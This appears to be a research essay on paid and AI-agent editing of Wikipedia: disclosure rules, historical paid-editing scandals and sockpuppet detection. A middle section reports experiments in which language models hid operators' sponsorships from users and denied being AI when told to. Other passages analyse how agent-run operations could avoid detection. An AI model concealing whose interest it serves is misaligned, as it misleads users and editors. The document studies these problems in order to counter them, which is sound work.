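A rule for agents could require disclosure from the account, the operator or the beneficiary (the company or cause that stands to gain).

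A rule could require any automated account to state on whose behalf it edits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes something similar for websites in general, with agents identifying themselves and the people who authorised them. Editors can easily check for the notice and block accounts without it, but they cannot tell whether it is true, and the agent can only disclose what it knows.

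A duty on the operator might read: "Whoever runs an agent must name the employer and client behind its edits, whatever instructions the agent received." This duty would apply even if the operator gave the agent only a vague goal, or if an agency withheld its client's name from the agent. Editors would still have to identify the operator, which is difficult when the account gives no reliable name.

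A rule that makes the beneficiary responsible for disclosure might read: "A company that commissions edits must ensure that whoever makes them discloses the company's role." Companies could then no longer blame their contractors. The word "commissions" is essential, because if the rule punished any company an agent praised, a rival could run a clumsy promotional agent to get that company punished. But editors would then need contracts or emails to prove that the company ordered the work. A company that has never used Wikipedia may also not have agreed to its terms.

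| Who must disclose | If the goal was vague | If the agent does not know the client | What a proven breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Depends on whether the agent recognises an interest | The rule fails | One replaceable account |
| Operator | The duty still applies | The duty still applies | Its other accounts, its clients and possibly a legal claim |
| Beneficiary | Applies if it commissioned edits | The duty still applies | Its reputation and possibly a legal claim |

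*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under the law on human agents, when an agent does not disclose its principal, the person it works for, others can treat the agent as though it were the principal. This gives them someone to hold responsible when a freelancer hides a client, but it gives Wikipedia's editors very little when the agent is a program with no money or legal standing.

The main duty to disclose should fall on the operator, since it gave the agent its instructions and can stop it. A notice on the account still helps patrollers, and beneficiaries should answer for work they knowingly commissioned. The existing terms may already cover most operators, but an explicit rule would prevent them from arguing that vague instructions exempt them.

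### Whether language models reveal an operator's interest

A disclosure duty on the account would work better if language models disclosed their operators' interests without being asked. Researchers tested for similar behavior in 2026, mostly with shopping assistants.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models help customers book flights. The operator's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them. Customers could take a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

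In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models still brought up the sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98% of the time, GPT-5.1 89%, and Grok 4.1 Fast a little over a third. Claude had been the most reluctant of these models to recommend the sponsor's flight, so a model's reluctance to promote a sponsor is a poor guide to whether it will disclose the sponsorship. Nobody had told the models to hide anything. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so the replies resembled an accurate edit that doesn't disclose who wanted it.

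*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two models from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. When they mentioned a sponsored alternative, both groups concealed the sponsorship about 70% of the time.

That last figure depends heavily on which model is the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, 33% of the open-weight models' replies concealed a sponsorship, with replies that mentioned no sponsored flight included in the total. With gpt-oss-120b judging the same replies, the figure was 5%, or about one in nine of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. In an early run, a judge that could read the models' private reasoning found concealment in just 3% of cases, because it took the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as a disclosure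 to the customer. Models clearly leave sponsorships out, but it is less certain that they do so most of the time.

Maier and colleagues also found that when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and to zero in OpenAI's. A Wikipedia editor cannot use this remedy, because the agent has finished writing before the editor sees anything.

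AI models disclose much less often when they are told to keep a secret. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models would admit to being AI. Most text models did so almost every time under ordinary conditions. When given a human character to play, most admitted it less than half the time, and when told to hide that they were AI, all of them admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents built on seven open-weight models worked for an employee who privately did not want to be paired with a colleague called Bob. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents revealed this preference. A moderate instruction reduced that to 29% and a strict one to 1%, but the agents also deceived others more often. TomWikiAssist's quick admission fits this pattern, since its operator is not known to have told it to keep quiet.

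In most of these tests, a model talks to someone it is supposed to help. An agent on a wiki writes for readers it never meets, and its disclosures belong on a user page or in an edit summary, not in the article. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use software tools, is closer to editing. In one task, a user asks the agent to move every item rated below 4.2 out of a shopping cart, including a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. An evaluator can check the cart to see whether the agent followed the instruction. A biased choice on a wiki is harder to prove, because no rating settles whether a warehouse software company deserves a mention in an article on inventory management.

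The experiments also did not measure how reliably an agent would name the client in every edit summary if an honest operator told it to. They do suggest that Wikipedia should not count on an agent to reveal an interest that its operator has told it to hide.

Disclosure may not protect readers much. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored title. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a clear "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, 40.7% chose a sponsored title, still nearly twice the search engine's share, and participants were worse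 at spotting the promoted books.

Wikipedia's readers don't see a label unless editors have put a warning banner on the article. In 2012, a Munich court upheld a ruling that a company's edits to German Wikipedia were covert advertising. The court held that nobody can expect readers to search user and talk pages for an editor's affiliation. Disclosure on Wikipedia is mainly for the editors who check the text. Salvi and colleagues did not test whether a label helps people like them, whose task is to look for bias.

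### Whether disclosure burdens only the honest

A company that declares its interest joins a crowded queue and its request may well fail, while a competitor that says nothing can publish at once. *Position* (2026), a paper on writing web content so that AI systems will use it in their answers, argues that businesses that hide their commercial motives do better than those that advertise openly, so more and more of them hide their motives. If the same holds on Wikipedia, the disclosure rules drive out honest firms and leave those that conceal their interest.

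The main reply is that the rules make concealment a breach in itself. An editor who objects to an accurate but selective paragraph only has to show that somebody paid for it and that its author did not say so. Otherwise the editor would have to show that the selection was unfair, which can take weeks of argument. The rules also help the Foundation. When its lawyers wrote to Wiki-PR in 2013, they relied on general prohibitions of fraud and of misrepresenting one's affiliation. Since 2014, they have been able to point to an explicit duty to disclose.

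How much that deters depends on what the promoter stands to lose. Keep v and s from the break-even calculation, with s now the survival chance of a hidden edit, and let a be the chance that editors accept a disclosed request. Let q be the chance that someone proves the concealment and F the loss that follows. If both routes cost the same to attempt, hiding pays when

(s − a)·v > q·F.

If an edit is worth 1,000 and has a 50% chance of surviving when the editor's interest is hidden (both figures are invented), hiding yields 500 on average. Disclosing yields 150, using Lumino's 15% approval rate for business drafts as the chance of success. Hiding is therefore worth an extra 350. An agency that would lose 10,000 worth of business if exposed does better to disclose once the chance of exposure exceeds 3.5%. An operator who would lose only an account worth 5 does better to hide even if exposure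 is certain.

A fairer and faster queue would help a little. If the acceptance rate rose to 30%, a 2% chance of proof would be enough to make the agency disclose. But editors cannot accept more requests just to encourage disclosure, because many rejected drafts are about companies that do not merit an article.

A company that edits without disclosing its interest can also suffer losses from outside Wikipedia. A competitor brought the Munich case, and competitors have the money and motive to investigate an edit that volunteers would let pass. For a known company, the harm from a lawsuit or an embarrassing news story can easily outweigh the value of a few favourable sentences.

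## How paid-editing firms worked and were caught

A disclosure rule deters hidden promotion only if somebody can prove that an editor was working for a client. Volunteers and journalists have proved this in dozens of cases since 2006. In the larger cases, the decisive evidence usually came from an angry customer, a former employee or a contract, rather than from the articles themselves. A firm that replaced its writers with AI agents would still leave some of this evidence.

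### Press releases and office networks

MyWikiBiz, a Pennsylvania business that began writing Wikipedia entries for companies in 2006, was open about its work. It issued a press release, and a few days later Wikipedia blocked its founder's account. Later firms still had to advertise, but they kept their account names secret.

Other editors were identified through their internet addresses. Wikipedia used to publish the address of anyone who edited without logging in, and large organisations often register addresses in their own name. In 2006, the press reported that congressional staff had edited articles about members of Congress. A year later, Virgil Griffith built WikiScanner, a searchable database that matched anonymous edits with the registered owners of the addresses. Most of the edits it found were minor or harmless, but some were embarrassing, and the press named the CIA, the Vatican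 and Diebold, a voting-machine maker. From 2014, an automated Twitter account called CongressEdits posted anonymous edits from congressional addresses as they happened.

A match proved only that someone with access to the network had made the edit, and that person could be a press officer or a visitor. People could also avoid a match by logging in or working from home. An AI agent typically runs on rented servers, so its address leads to a cloud company, as it did on DseWiki. Outsiders are also losing this method. The Signpost reported in October 2025 that English Wikipedia was about to hide the addresses of people who edit without logging in, as several other language editions already did.

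A shared IP address can also connect otherwise unrelated articles. In June 2011, the trade magazine PR Week reported on an unnamed London "fixer" who offered to "cleanse" entries. The magazine counted 42 edits from a single IP address, most of which removed criticism or added praise. The edited articles included those on a property developer, a Saudi tycoon and an English earl.

That December, the blogger Tim Ireland, The Independent and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Bell Pottinger, one of Britain's largest public relations companies, had manipulated Wikipedia articles for its clients. After the story, the company could replace its Wikipedia accounts more easily than it could change its name.

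### Wiki-PR

Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in Austin, Texas, in 2010. The firm found customers through aggressive email marketing, offering to edit their Wikipedia pages directly through a network of established editors and administrators. It claimed to manage the Wikipedia presence of more than 12,000 clients.

The firm edited through hundreds of accounts. French maintained that these were not sockpuppets because the firm paid hundreds of real people. This was a poor defence, since Wikipedia's rules also forbid recruiting people to push an employer's line. But the distinction matters to investigators because accounts that belong to different people in different homes share few technical details.

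Wiki-PR needed sources to get an article past reviewers, because Wikipedia expects a company to have had independent coverage before it gets an entry. The firm planted articles about its clients on websites that accept contributions from anyone, then cited them. A patroller who clicked on a citation would find a real page that supported the sentence. But the firm kept using the same websites, and editors who searched Wikipedia for links to those sites found one client after another.

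Editors had started investigating in 2012. Links between the articles suggested a single business, and its customers confirmed which one. Four spoke anonymously to Simon Owens of The Daily Dot, whose article appeared on 8 October 2013. Two more, the travel site Priceline and Emad Rahim, spoke to Vice.

Wikipedia's editors blocked more than 250 accounts. On 25 October, they banned Wiki-PR and all its employees, contractors and owners. The Wikimedia Foundation had merely "monitored" the inquiry, according to The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015), and its executive director took almost two weeks to respond to Owens's article. In November, the Foundation's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter. French told The Guardian that the firm was working with the Foundation to sort the matter out. The Foundation denied negotiating and told Wiki-PR that any request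 to resume editing should go to the community.

French and Fisher had already started a second firm, Status Labs, in 2012. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that, according to former employees, Status Labs kept editing clients' articles after the ban. If they are right, the ban failed to stop French and Fisher even though it named them personally, because editors would have had to recognise their work again under new accounts. Wiki-PR's website was still advertising its services in June 2025.

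Bad publicity also does little to deter some of the customers. The Signpost wrote in 2020 that many of the worst offenders in paid editing were questionable financial businesses, such as currency traders and some cryptocurrency firms, or outright scam artists. An airline might drop an agency after one bad headline, but a seller of worthless investments has little reputation to protect and may want the article for only a few months.

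### Orangemoody

On 31 August 2015, English Wikipedia's administrators blocked 381 accounts that they believed one group controlled. They named the case Orangemoody after the first account they identified. Whoever ran the accounts had found a better way to reach customers than mass email.

According to The Signpost, members of the network read drafts that reviewers at Articles for Creation had declined and picked subjects that seemed able to pay. One set of accounts then wrote improved versions. Next, someone contacted the company or person, posed as an experienced Wikipedian and offered to publish the article for a fee.

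A second set of accounts published the drafts. These accounts had made many small, useless edits to become "autoconfirmed", a status that lets an account move a draft into the encyclopedia. English Wikipedia normally grants this status automatically after four days and ten edits. Soon after the move, another helper account marked the new page as reviewed so that patrollers would skip it.

After the first payment, the network offered to protect the customer's article from vandalism and deletion for a monthly fee, which was $30 in the confirmed cases. Some of its accounts also successfully requested the deletion of groups of pages, and investigators suspected these deletions were meant to frighten other customers into paying.

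The network was caught because of its extortion. Complaints about demands for money, and about articles that had disappeared despite payment, had been arriving in anonymous comments in deletion discussions, emails to Wikipedia's volunteer help desk and messages to individual administrators. They didn't look like one scheme until someone put them together. The inquiry began in early July and took two months, and this time Foundation staff helped by working with the complainants.

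In a statement quoted by Softpedia, the administrators said they had linked all 381 accounts through "both technical data and behavioural evidence". According to Slate (2015), CheckUsers found that the accounts had been active between April and August, but suspected that they had started earlier. Wikimedia keeps the technical records for only about three months, so April is probably as far back as the evidence went, not when the scheme began. Risker, a volunteer who worked on the case, told The Signpost that the CheckUser tool was not very efficient against a large number of accounts that each used several IP addresses.

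A bot written for the purpose blocked all the accounts at once, so the controller had no warning. Administrators also deleted most of the articles, partly to protect the articles' subjects from further demands. The Signpost counted 254 deletions, while Splinter's *Wikipedia editors just banned 381 accounts* gives the Foundation's figure of 210.

Nobody caught the person or people in charge. The Signpost suspected that the operation might have continued if its controller had been less greedy, and it knew of no paying customer who had come forward simply to report the arrangement. Satisfied customers had little reason to do so, since they might lose their articles.

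If all 254 articles had brought in $30 each a month, the known income would have been $7,620 a month, plus publication fees of unknown size. That is not much to share among several people who have to write the articles, contact the customers and look after 381 accounts. An operator with AI agents could keep nearly all of it. Making ten qualifying edits on each account takes 3,810 edits, which the agents on DseWiki would have finished in under ten days at their average rate.

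### A list of rejected drafts is a list of customers

The Orangemoody investigators called the use of declined drafts to find clients "a new wrinkle" in paid editing. A salesperson can learn from a declined draft which company wants an article, that someone there has already worked on getting one, and, from the reviewer's comments, what was wrong with it. Wiki-PR, by contrast, had to email companies that might have no interest in Wikipedia.

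The applicants are also easy to deceive, because most have never dealt with Wikipedia and cannot tell a real reviewer from an impostor. The general manager of Quality Villas, a holiday company caught up in the case, had tried to create a page for the business in June 2015, two to three months before the blocks. Wikipedia's *Article Wizard*, the form for starting a draft, still warns of an "ongoing scam" by people who impersonate volunteers and ask for payment. Lumino says some vendors publish the customer's draft on a lookalike website, so the customer pays for an article that never appears on Wikipedia.

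A person working by hand can read a limited number of drafts and write to a limited number of companies. An AI agent could check every rejection the day it happened, rewrite the draft to meet the reviewer's objections, find the marketing director's address and send a personal offer. In Lumino's audit, reviewers rejected 85% of the drafts about businesses, and each rejection would give such an agent another company to contact.

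After the Orangemoody case, 63 of the 84 readers who answered a poll in The Signpost wanted stronger controls on creating pages. Such controls would keep out more promotional articles, but they would also produce more rejected applicants for a scheme like Orangemoody to approach.

Wikipedia could hide declined drafts from the public. That would cut off the supply of names, but other volunteers could no longer rescue good drafts or check reviewers' decisions. Reviewers do need checking. In a case The Signpost reported in January 2018, the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that settles the most serious disputes on English Wikipedia, found that an administrator and another editor had broken the rules on paid editing, and barred both from reviewing drafts.

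### Stings, leaks and former staff

In 2020, two administrators of French Wikipedia posed as customers and asked paid-editing firms for examples of past work. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reports that French editors then shut down more than 200 accounts. They attributed 80 of these to several public relations firms that specialised in Wikipedia. The other 120 or so probably belonged to communications departments that only wanted to edit articles about their own companies.

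The method works even when the edits contain no mistakes. A firm that sells a secret service to strangers has to convince them that it can deliver, and its best proof is an article it wrote that has not been deleted. Investigators who see that article can look up the account behind it and search for related accounts and edits. This would also work if an AI agent had written the article, as long as the firm was still looking for new customers and believed the request was genuine.

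Journalists have had to rely more on insiders who decided to talk. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on Portland Communications, a London firm whose clients included Qatar. Six former employees said Qatar had asked the firm to make criticism less prominent on Wikipedia. After an earlier exposure, Portland had hired a middleman to make the edits. One former employee recalled the question as "how we could keep doing it without getting caught".

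According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, the edits qualified unfavourable coverage or buried it under more flattering material. They also obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professionals prefer small, gradual changes because they tend to last longer. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the allegations.

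The reporters spent months winning their sources' trust, because people in public relations usually sign strict nondisclosure agreements. Some of the edits were meant to improve Qatar's image before the 2022 World Cup, and the full story came out more than three years after the tournament. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* connects the allegations with the embarrassment over the February 2026 resignation of Tim Allan, the founder of Portland, who was then the British prime minister's communications chief.

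A contract exposed a much smaller job, unrelated to the London firm, in Portland, Oregon. In 2024, the office of Rene Gonzalez, then a city commissioner, paid a public relations company $6,400 to help update the Wikipedia article about him. The contract had a strict nondisclosure clause, but state law requires the city to give a copy of its contracts to anyone who asks. According to The Signpost, the company was to draft the text and a member of the commissioner's staff was to submit it, so the account alone would have revealed only a city employee. The staff member requested the changes on the talk page rather than covertly rewriting the article. The city auditor fined Gonzalez $2,400, but a judge later threw out the fine because there had been no proper hearing.

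Evidence of payment can surface years after the edits. In *I have been asked by Jeffrey Epstein*, the volunteer reporter Smallbones (2020) described years of editing on the article about Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of soliciting a minor. The release of 20,000 of Epstein's emails in November 2025, more than five years after the suspicious edits became public knowledge, revealed what the paid editors had planned and how they had reported their progress. The Signpost reported in February 2026 that in one message Epstein complained to a man named Seckel, who was seeking payment for the work, that nobody had mentioned "a 10k fee per month".

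Some evidence of paid editing is public. In 2025, the Arbitration Committee removed an administrator's rights over undisclosed paid editing and a conflict of interest. The Signpost notes that the administrator had linked several times to a LinkedIn page that clearly showed the job, and had removed a warning about promotional content from the employer's article. In September 2025, the legal news site Law.com examined the editing history of articles about large law firms. According to The Signpost, it found that some firms used consultants who disclosed their work, and it quoted a commercial editor who did not disclose. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) recommends Wikipedia's public investigations as a source of leads for reporters.

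A campaign that produced articles about the composer David Woodard in 335 languages comes closest to what a careful operator might do with agents, though it has no known link to a public relations firm. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Volunteer Uncovers Decade-Long Campaign That Created 335 Articles About One Composer* reports that between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 accounts each created a single Woodard article after first building credibility through unrelated edits. No account had a suspicious history of its own. Their shared subject connected them, and it still took about a decade for a volunteer to notice. An agency that used one account per article for 183 different clients would not have left that connection.

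### What an agent-run operation would still leave behind

| Case | What exposed it | Would an agent-run operation leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| MyWikiBiz, 2006 | Advertising for customers | Yes, if it sells to the public |
| Organisations found by WikiScanner, 2007 | Office network addresses | Rarely |
| Bell Pottinger, 2011 | Investigation by journalists and a blogger | Yes, if clients or staff will talk |
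| Wiki-PR, 2013 | The same poor sources in many articles, then customers who talked | The sources only if the operator is careless; the customers yes |
| Orangemoody, 2015 | Customers' complaints, then technical records and similar edits | Complaints if it cheats people; the rest less reliably |
| French firms, 2020 | Samples of past work | Yes, if it has to win over new customers |
| Woodard articles, 2025 | One subject in hundreds of languages | Yes for one subject, no for many unrelated clients |
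| An administrator, 2025 | A public job profile | Only if a real person uses the account |
| Epstein's article, 2025 | Emails about plans and fees | Yes, if the client hires someone |
| Portland, Oregon, 2024 | A public contract | Yes, but mostly for public bodies |
| Portland Communications, 2026 | Former employees | Much less often |

Automation mainly removes the evidence that employees create. Wiki-PR's staff reused websites because finding new ones took effort, but an agent can look for new sources for every client. Portland's former employees could describe the work because the firm had needed people to do it. If two partners run the agents themselves, a reporter can approach only those two, and both have a lot to lose.

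Agents have habits too. Those on DseWiki left messages so similar that researchers could follow them from site to site. An operator who gives 50 agents the same model and instructions may well get 50 accounts that favor the same sources and phrasing. But the operator can easily vary the instructions, while an agency would find it hard to retrain 50 writers.

A firm that edits for money has to find clients, agree a price and receive payment, whether people or AI agents make the edits. Each step leaves messages or records with someone outside the firm. Clients can also fall out with the firm, go bankrupt or have their emails published. Exposure still depends on someone having a reason to look, and volunteers have no power to demand bank records or private correspondence.

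A company that runs its own agent avoids even these risks, because it doesn't need to advertise and has no outside contract or invoice to leak. Investigators are left with only the beneficiary, who is named at the top of the article. That name is a useful clue but, as with TomWikiAssist's article on Constitutional AI, weak evidence of who ordered the edit. The 120 accounts that French editors attributed to communications departments suggest that companies were already doing much of this work themselves in 2020, when a person still had to write the text. Cheap agents make it easier for other companies to do the same. As a result, the market for paid editing may shrink, and with it the supply of customers, samples and complaints that investigators have used as evidence.

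### The operations nobody found

All of these operations were caught. Operations that avoided their mistakes are missing from the record, so the known cases exaggerate how often paid editors cheat their customers or leave a trail of bad sources.

Suppose there are 100 paid-editing operations (the numbers here are invented). Fifty are noisy: they advertise widely and quarrel with customers. The other 50 are quiet. If investigators catch 40% of the noisy ones and 2% of the quiet ones, the public learns of 20 noisy operations and one quiet one. Anyone who studied only those 21 cases would conclude that paid editors nearly always give themselves away, even though half of the operations rarely do.

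Two of the cases suggest that ordinary patrolling misses some paid editing. The French administrators found their leads by asking for samples instead of waiting for suspicious edits, and they uncovered more than 200 accounts that were still free to edit. Wiki-PR claimed to have 12,000 clients, which would be nearly 50 for each account that editors blocked. Either the firm was exaggerating heavily, which is likely enough for a sales pitch, or editors found only part of its work. Neither case gives a rate that applies to Wikipedia as a whole.

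The same problem will make it hard to tell whether AI agents are making things worse. If agents let all 100 operations in the example become quiet, investigators would catch two instead of 21. If the number of operations then doubled, investigators would catch four, so Wikipedia would have far fewer scandals even though it had twice as much hidden promotion.

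## Linking accounts that have one controller

An operator with replaceable accounts loses little when editors block one of them, unless that account leads them to the others. In the break-even calculation, the agent's operator still made a profit when patrollers removed 95 of every 100 promotional edits. Suppose each removal also gave investigators a small chance of finding and deleting another of the operator's articles, again worth 1,000. With the other invented figures unchanged, the operator would start to lose money once that chance passed about 4%. Investigators could therefore do a lot of good by correctly linking only a few accounts. If they link accounts wrongly, an innocent volunteer can lose an account with years of work behind it.

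English Wikipedia's editors have long linked such accounts by hand. Mantzarlis reports that Wikipedia data list almost 28,000 users who ran two or more accounts for deceptive purposes. In a research project on finding sockpuppets, Wikimedia (2020) counted 18,491 groups in September 2020 with a total of 162,423 accounts, or about nine per group. Both figures cover only the cases that investigators recognised.

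### From an accusation to a block

Suppose an editor notices three accounts, all a few weeks old. One has praised a hotel, another a dentist and the third a software company, and all three cited the same little-known business magazine. The editor opens a case under the name of the oldest account. Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page requires the accuser to link to specific edits that suggest a connection, and investigators will not take up a vague complaint. In *How to file a good SPI* (sockpuppet investigation), Blablubbs prefers two edits and a concise description to a long account of a pattern with no links. Private evidence from outside Wikipedia goes to the CheckUsers instead. The accuser does not have to notify the accused editors and usually should not.

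An administrator or a clerk (a volunteer who helps run the cases) then compares how the accounts behave. Typical evidence includes which articles and topics the accounts edit, when they were created, when they are active and how they vote in disagreements. Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets describes this comparison as the most important tool for reaching a decision. In the example, the shared magazine source is very weak evidence if hundreds of editors cite it, but if only these three accounts have ever cited it, coincidence is unlikely.

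When the behaviour is suspicious but not clear enough for a block, the accuser can request a CheckUser comparison. Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases advises against requesting one when the accounts are obviously connected, because administrators can block those on behaviour alone. The CheckUser compares the internet addresses each account has used and technical details of the browser. The tool can also list the accounts that have used a given address, so a check on three accounts may reveal a fourth that nobody had accused.

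The result is an estimate of how likely the accounts are to be connected, because two colleagues in one office can share an address, and one person can use different addresses at home and at work. According to Blablubbs, recent changes to the tool sometimes let CheckUsers see data for accounts that have not edited for months or even years, but this is less likely the older the account's last edit is.

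If the evidence is convincing, an administrator blocks the sockpuppets indefinitely and decides whether to block the main account as well. The case then goes into a public archive, where editors can look up the controller's habits the next time similar accounts appear.

On 11 December 2025, the investigations page listed 80 unfinished cases and carried an appeal for more administrators to help. CheckUsers had completed the technical comparison in 35 of them, and one of those 35 had been open since 13 August. Administrators had closed some other cases within minutes, so the process can be quick when the answer is obvious. The judgement that follows the technical check is often the slow part, and careful promoters would cause the most work at that stage.

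### What investigators may look up

CheckUsers may run a technical comparison of accounts only if somebody has supplied clear behavioural evidence of sockpuppetry. Editors call a check without such evidence "fishing". CheckUsers also refuse to check people who ask for a check to prove their innocence, and they almost never publicly connect a named account with an IP address.

Volunteers watch for overuse of CheckUser, even by the Wikimedia Foundation. The Signpost reported that in May 2025, the Arbitration Committee learned that a Foundation employee had used the tool on a mass scale on English Wikipedia. After the committee raised concerns, the Foundation gave it a confidential explanation and began an internal inquiry.

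This caution protects people who have a legitimate reason for a second account. Someone who edits articles on politics in a country that imprisons Wikipedia editors, for example, could be in danger if someone exposed the link between their accounts. But the rule also protects a promoter whose edits never arouse suspicion, since no one can request a check without first noticing something.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025) describes software that uses signals of fraud and abuse to flag suspicious accounts to CheckUsers, so an investigation no longer has to begin with an editor's accusation. Wikimedia's developers marked the project as finished in autumn 2025. They have not published the signals, which makes the system harder to evade but prevents outsiders from judging how often it flags innocent editors.

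Until November 2025, English Wikipedia publicly showed the IP addresses of people who edited without registering. It now gives each of them a temporary account with a name such as "~2025-01234-78", according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025). More than a thousand other wikis had already made the change. According to *Temporary account IP viewer*, the software ties the account to a browser cookie that expires three months after the first edit. Someone who edits from a phone and a laptop therefore appears under two names, and gets new ones after three months.

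Under Wikipedia's temporary account IP viewer policy, administrators can still see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts once they accept the rules. Other editors can apply for access if they have had an account for six months, have made at least 300 edits and can show that they need it, for example to fight vandalism. In December 2025, 330 editors had this right, or 1,155 people including administrators. The software logs each use, and only CheckUsers can read the log.

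| Who | Addresses behind temporary accounts | Addresses behind registered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and most editors | Hidden | Hidden |
| Administrators and approved viewers | Visible, with each use logged | Hidden |
| CheckUsers | Visible | Visible when the evidence justifies a check |

People who can view temporary accounts' IP addresses may say publicly that two of these accounts share an address if they reasonably believe it is necessary, but they generally may not publish the address itself. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December 2025 revision that explicitly forbids administrators to link a temporary account to its IP address in the public reason for a block. CheckUsers also usually won't link a registered account to a temporary one, because any of the 1,155 people with access could then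 look up the registered user's address. If a promoter uses both kinds of account, the public record may therefore contain little of the evidence used to decide the case.

For paid editing, the change probably matters more to journalists than to CheckUsers. Journalists lose the method behind WikiScanner, but CheckUsers can still check registered accounts like those of Wiki-PR and Orangemoody.

### Style, timing and shared articles

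Software could take over some of the work of comparing accounts. Most attempts use public evidence of an account's writing style, when and how often it edits, which articles it edits, or a combination of these.

Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, concentrated on writing style. They collected 623 cases, each involving a pair of editors. Wikipedia's investigators had confirmed 305 and rejected 105, and the researchers made up the other 213 from editors whom nobody had accused. They used comments on talk pages, where people write more freely than in articles. In one confirmed case, both accounts tended to leave out the space after a full stop. The program measured hundreds of small differences of this kind and judged whether the two editors were the same person. It achieved an F1 score of about 73%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number that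 is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that reads public comments doesn't need anyone's IP address, which Solorio and colleagues also saw as a benefit for privacy. But such a program could expose the legitimate second accounts that the CheckUser rules protect.

*Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* (Sakib and Spezzano, 2022) describes a program that detects sockpuppets from an account's activity and the meaning of what it wrote. On a dataset that included 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets, the program reached an F1 of 82%, and 73% when it used only an account's first edit. If first-edit detection worked as well in practice, patrollers could look at a suspicious account before it had done much harm.

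Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, so Mielinytė and Ross (2023) rebuilt several earlier models for *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* and tested them on the same 4,966 accounts, half of them sockpuppets. The best version of the style-based model found only 38.5% of the sockpuppets, but the test was hard on this model because it was designed to match pairs of editors and had to be converted to judge single accounts. A model that used activity instead of text found 69% but also flagged 28% of legitimate accounts. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the share of sockpuppets found to 78% and lowered the share of legitimate accounts flagged to 23%. RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained further for this task, did best, finding 84.4% of the sockpuppets and flagging 9.8% of the legitimate accounts.

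Mielinytė and Ross started with 20,361 sockpuppets but dropped every account that had never edited a talk page, which left 2,483, or about one in eight. Their best result therefore applies only to sockpuppets that have edited talk pages. A promoter's account that adds two sentences to an article and never joins a discussion would leave no talk-page text for the model to analyze.

Shared articles can help link accounts even when an account posts no comments. Wikimedia examined 996 known sockpuppet groups active in 2020. In 588 of them, or 59%, an investigator could start from any account and reach all the others through shared pages (A edited the same page as B, B the same page as C, and so on). In another 40%, at least one account had no page in common with the rest. The share of groups fully linked by shared pages is probably lower among those nobody has caught, because editing the same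 pages is one of the things that gets accounts noticed.

Wikimedia's researchers used this idea in a prototype called SimilarEditors. For a given account, it listed others that had edited similar pages at similar times, and a CheckUser made the final decision. The researchers preferred a list to a score because a CheckUser can see why two accounts appear on it together. Wikimedia had paused the deployment by July 2023. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) proposed software that would compare the meaning of edits and pick out accounts with extremely similar ones for closer examination, again with human investigators making the decision.

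### Learning a group's habits from one account

An investigator often has one account that is clearly misbehaving and several others that might belong to the same person. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, designed their test for this situation. They collected data from 23,610 investigations, of which 13,549 were usable. A usable investigation had at least ten edits by the main account, at least five by its other sockpuppets, and at least as many by innocent people as by sockpuppets. The innocent people's edits came from the same articles and period as the sockpuppets' edits.

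In each investigation, the researchers treated the sockpuppet with the most edits as the main account. The model learned from that account's edits and then had to pick out the edits of the other sockpuppets. Earlier studies had trained on a mixture of accounts from each group, so if a controller wrote differently on a second account, the training data might already have included examples of the change, which a real investigator would not have had.

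The model used only the article's title and the edit summary, not the edit itself. RoBERTa converted this text into numbers, and a second network, the encoder, learned to arrange the edits by author. The encoder was trained on three edits at a time, two by the sockpuppet group and one by somebody else, to place the first two closer together and the third farther away. A final step classified each new edit as belonging to the group or not.

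A few dozen edit summaries are too few to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers first prepared a general model on 12,194 of the investigations, using a method called Reptile. Its central step is

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ).

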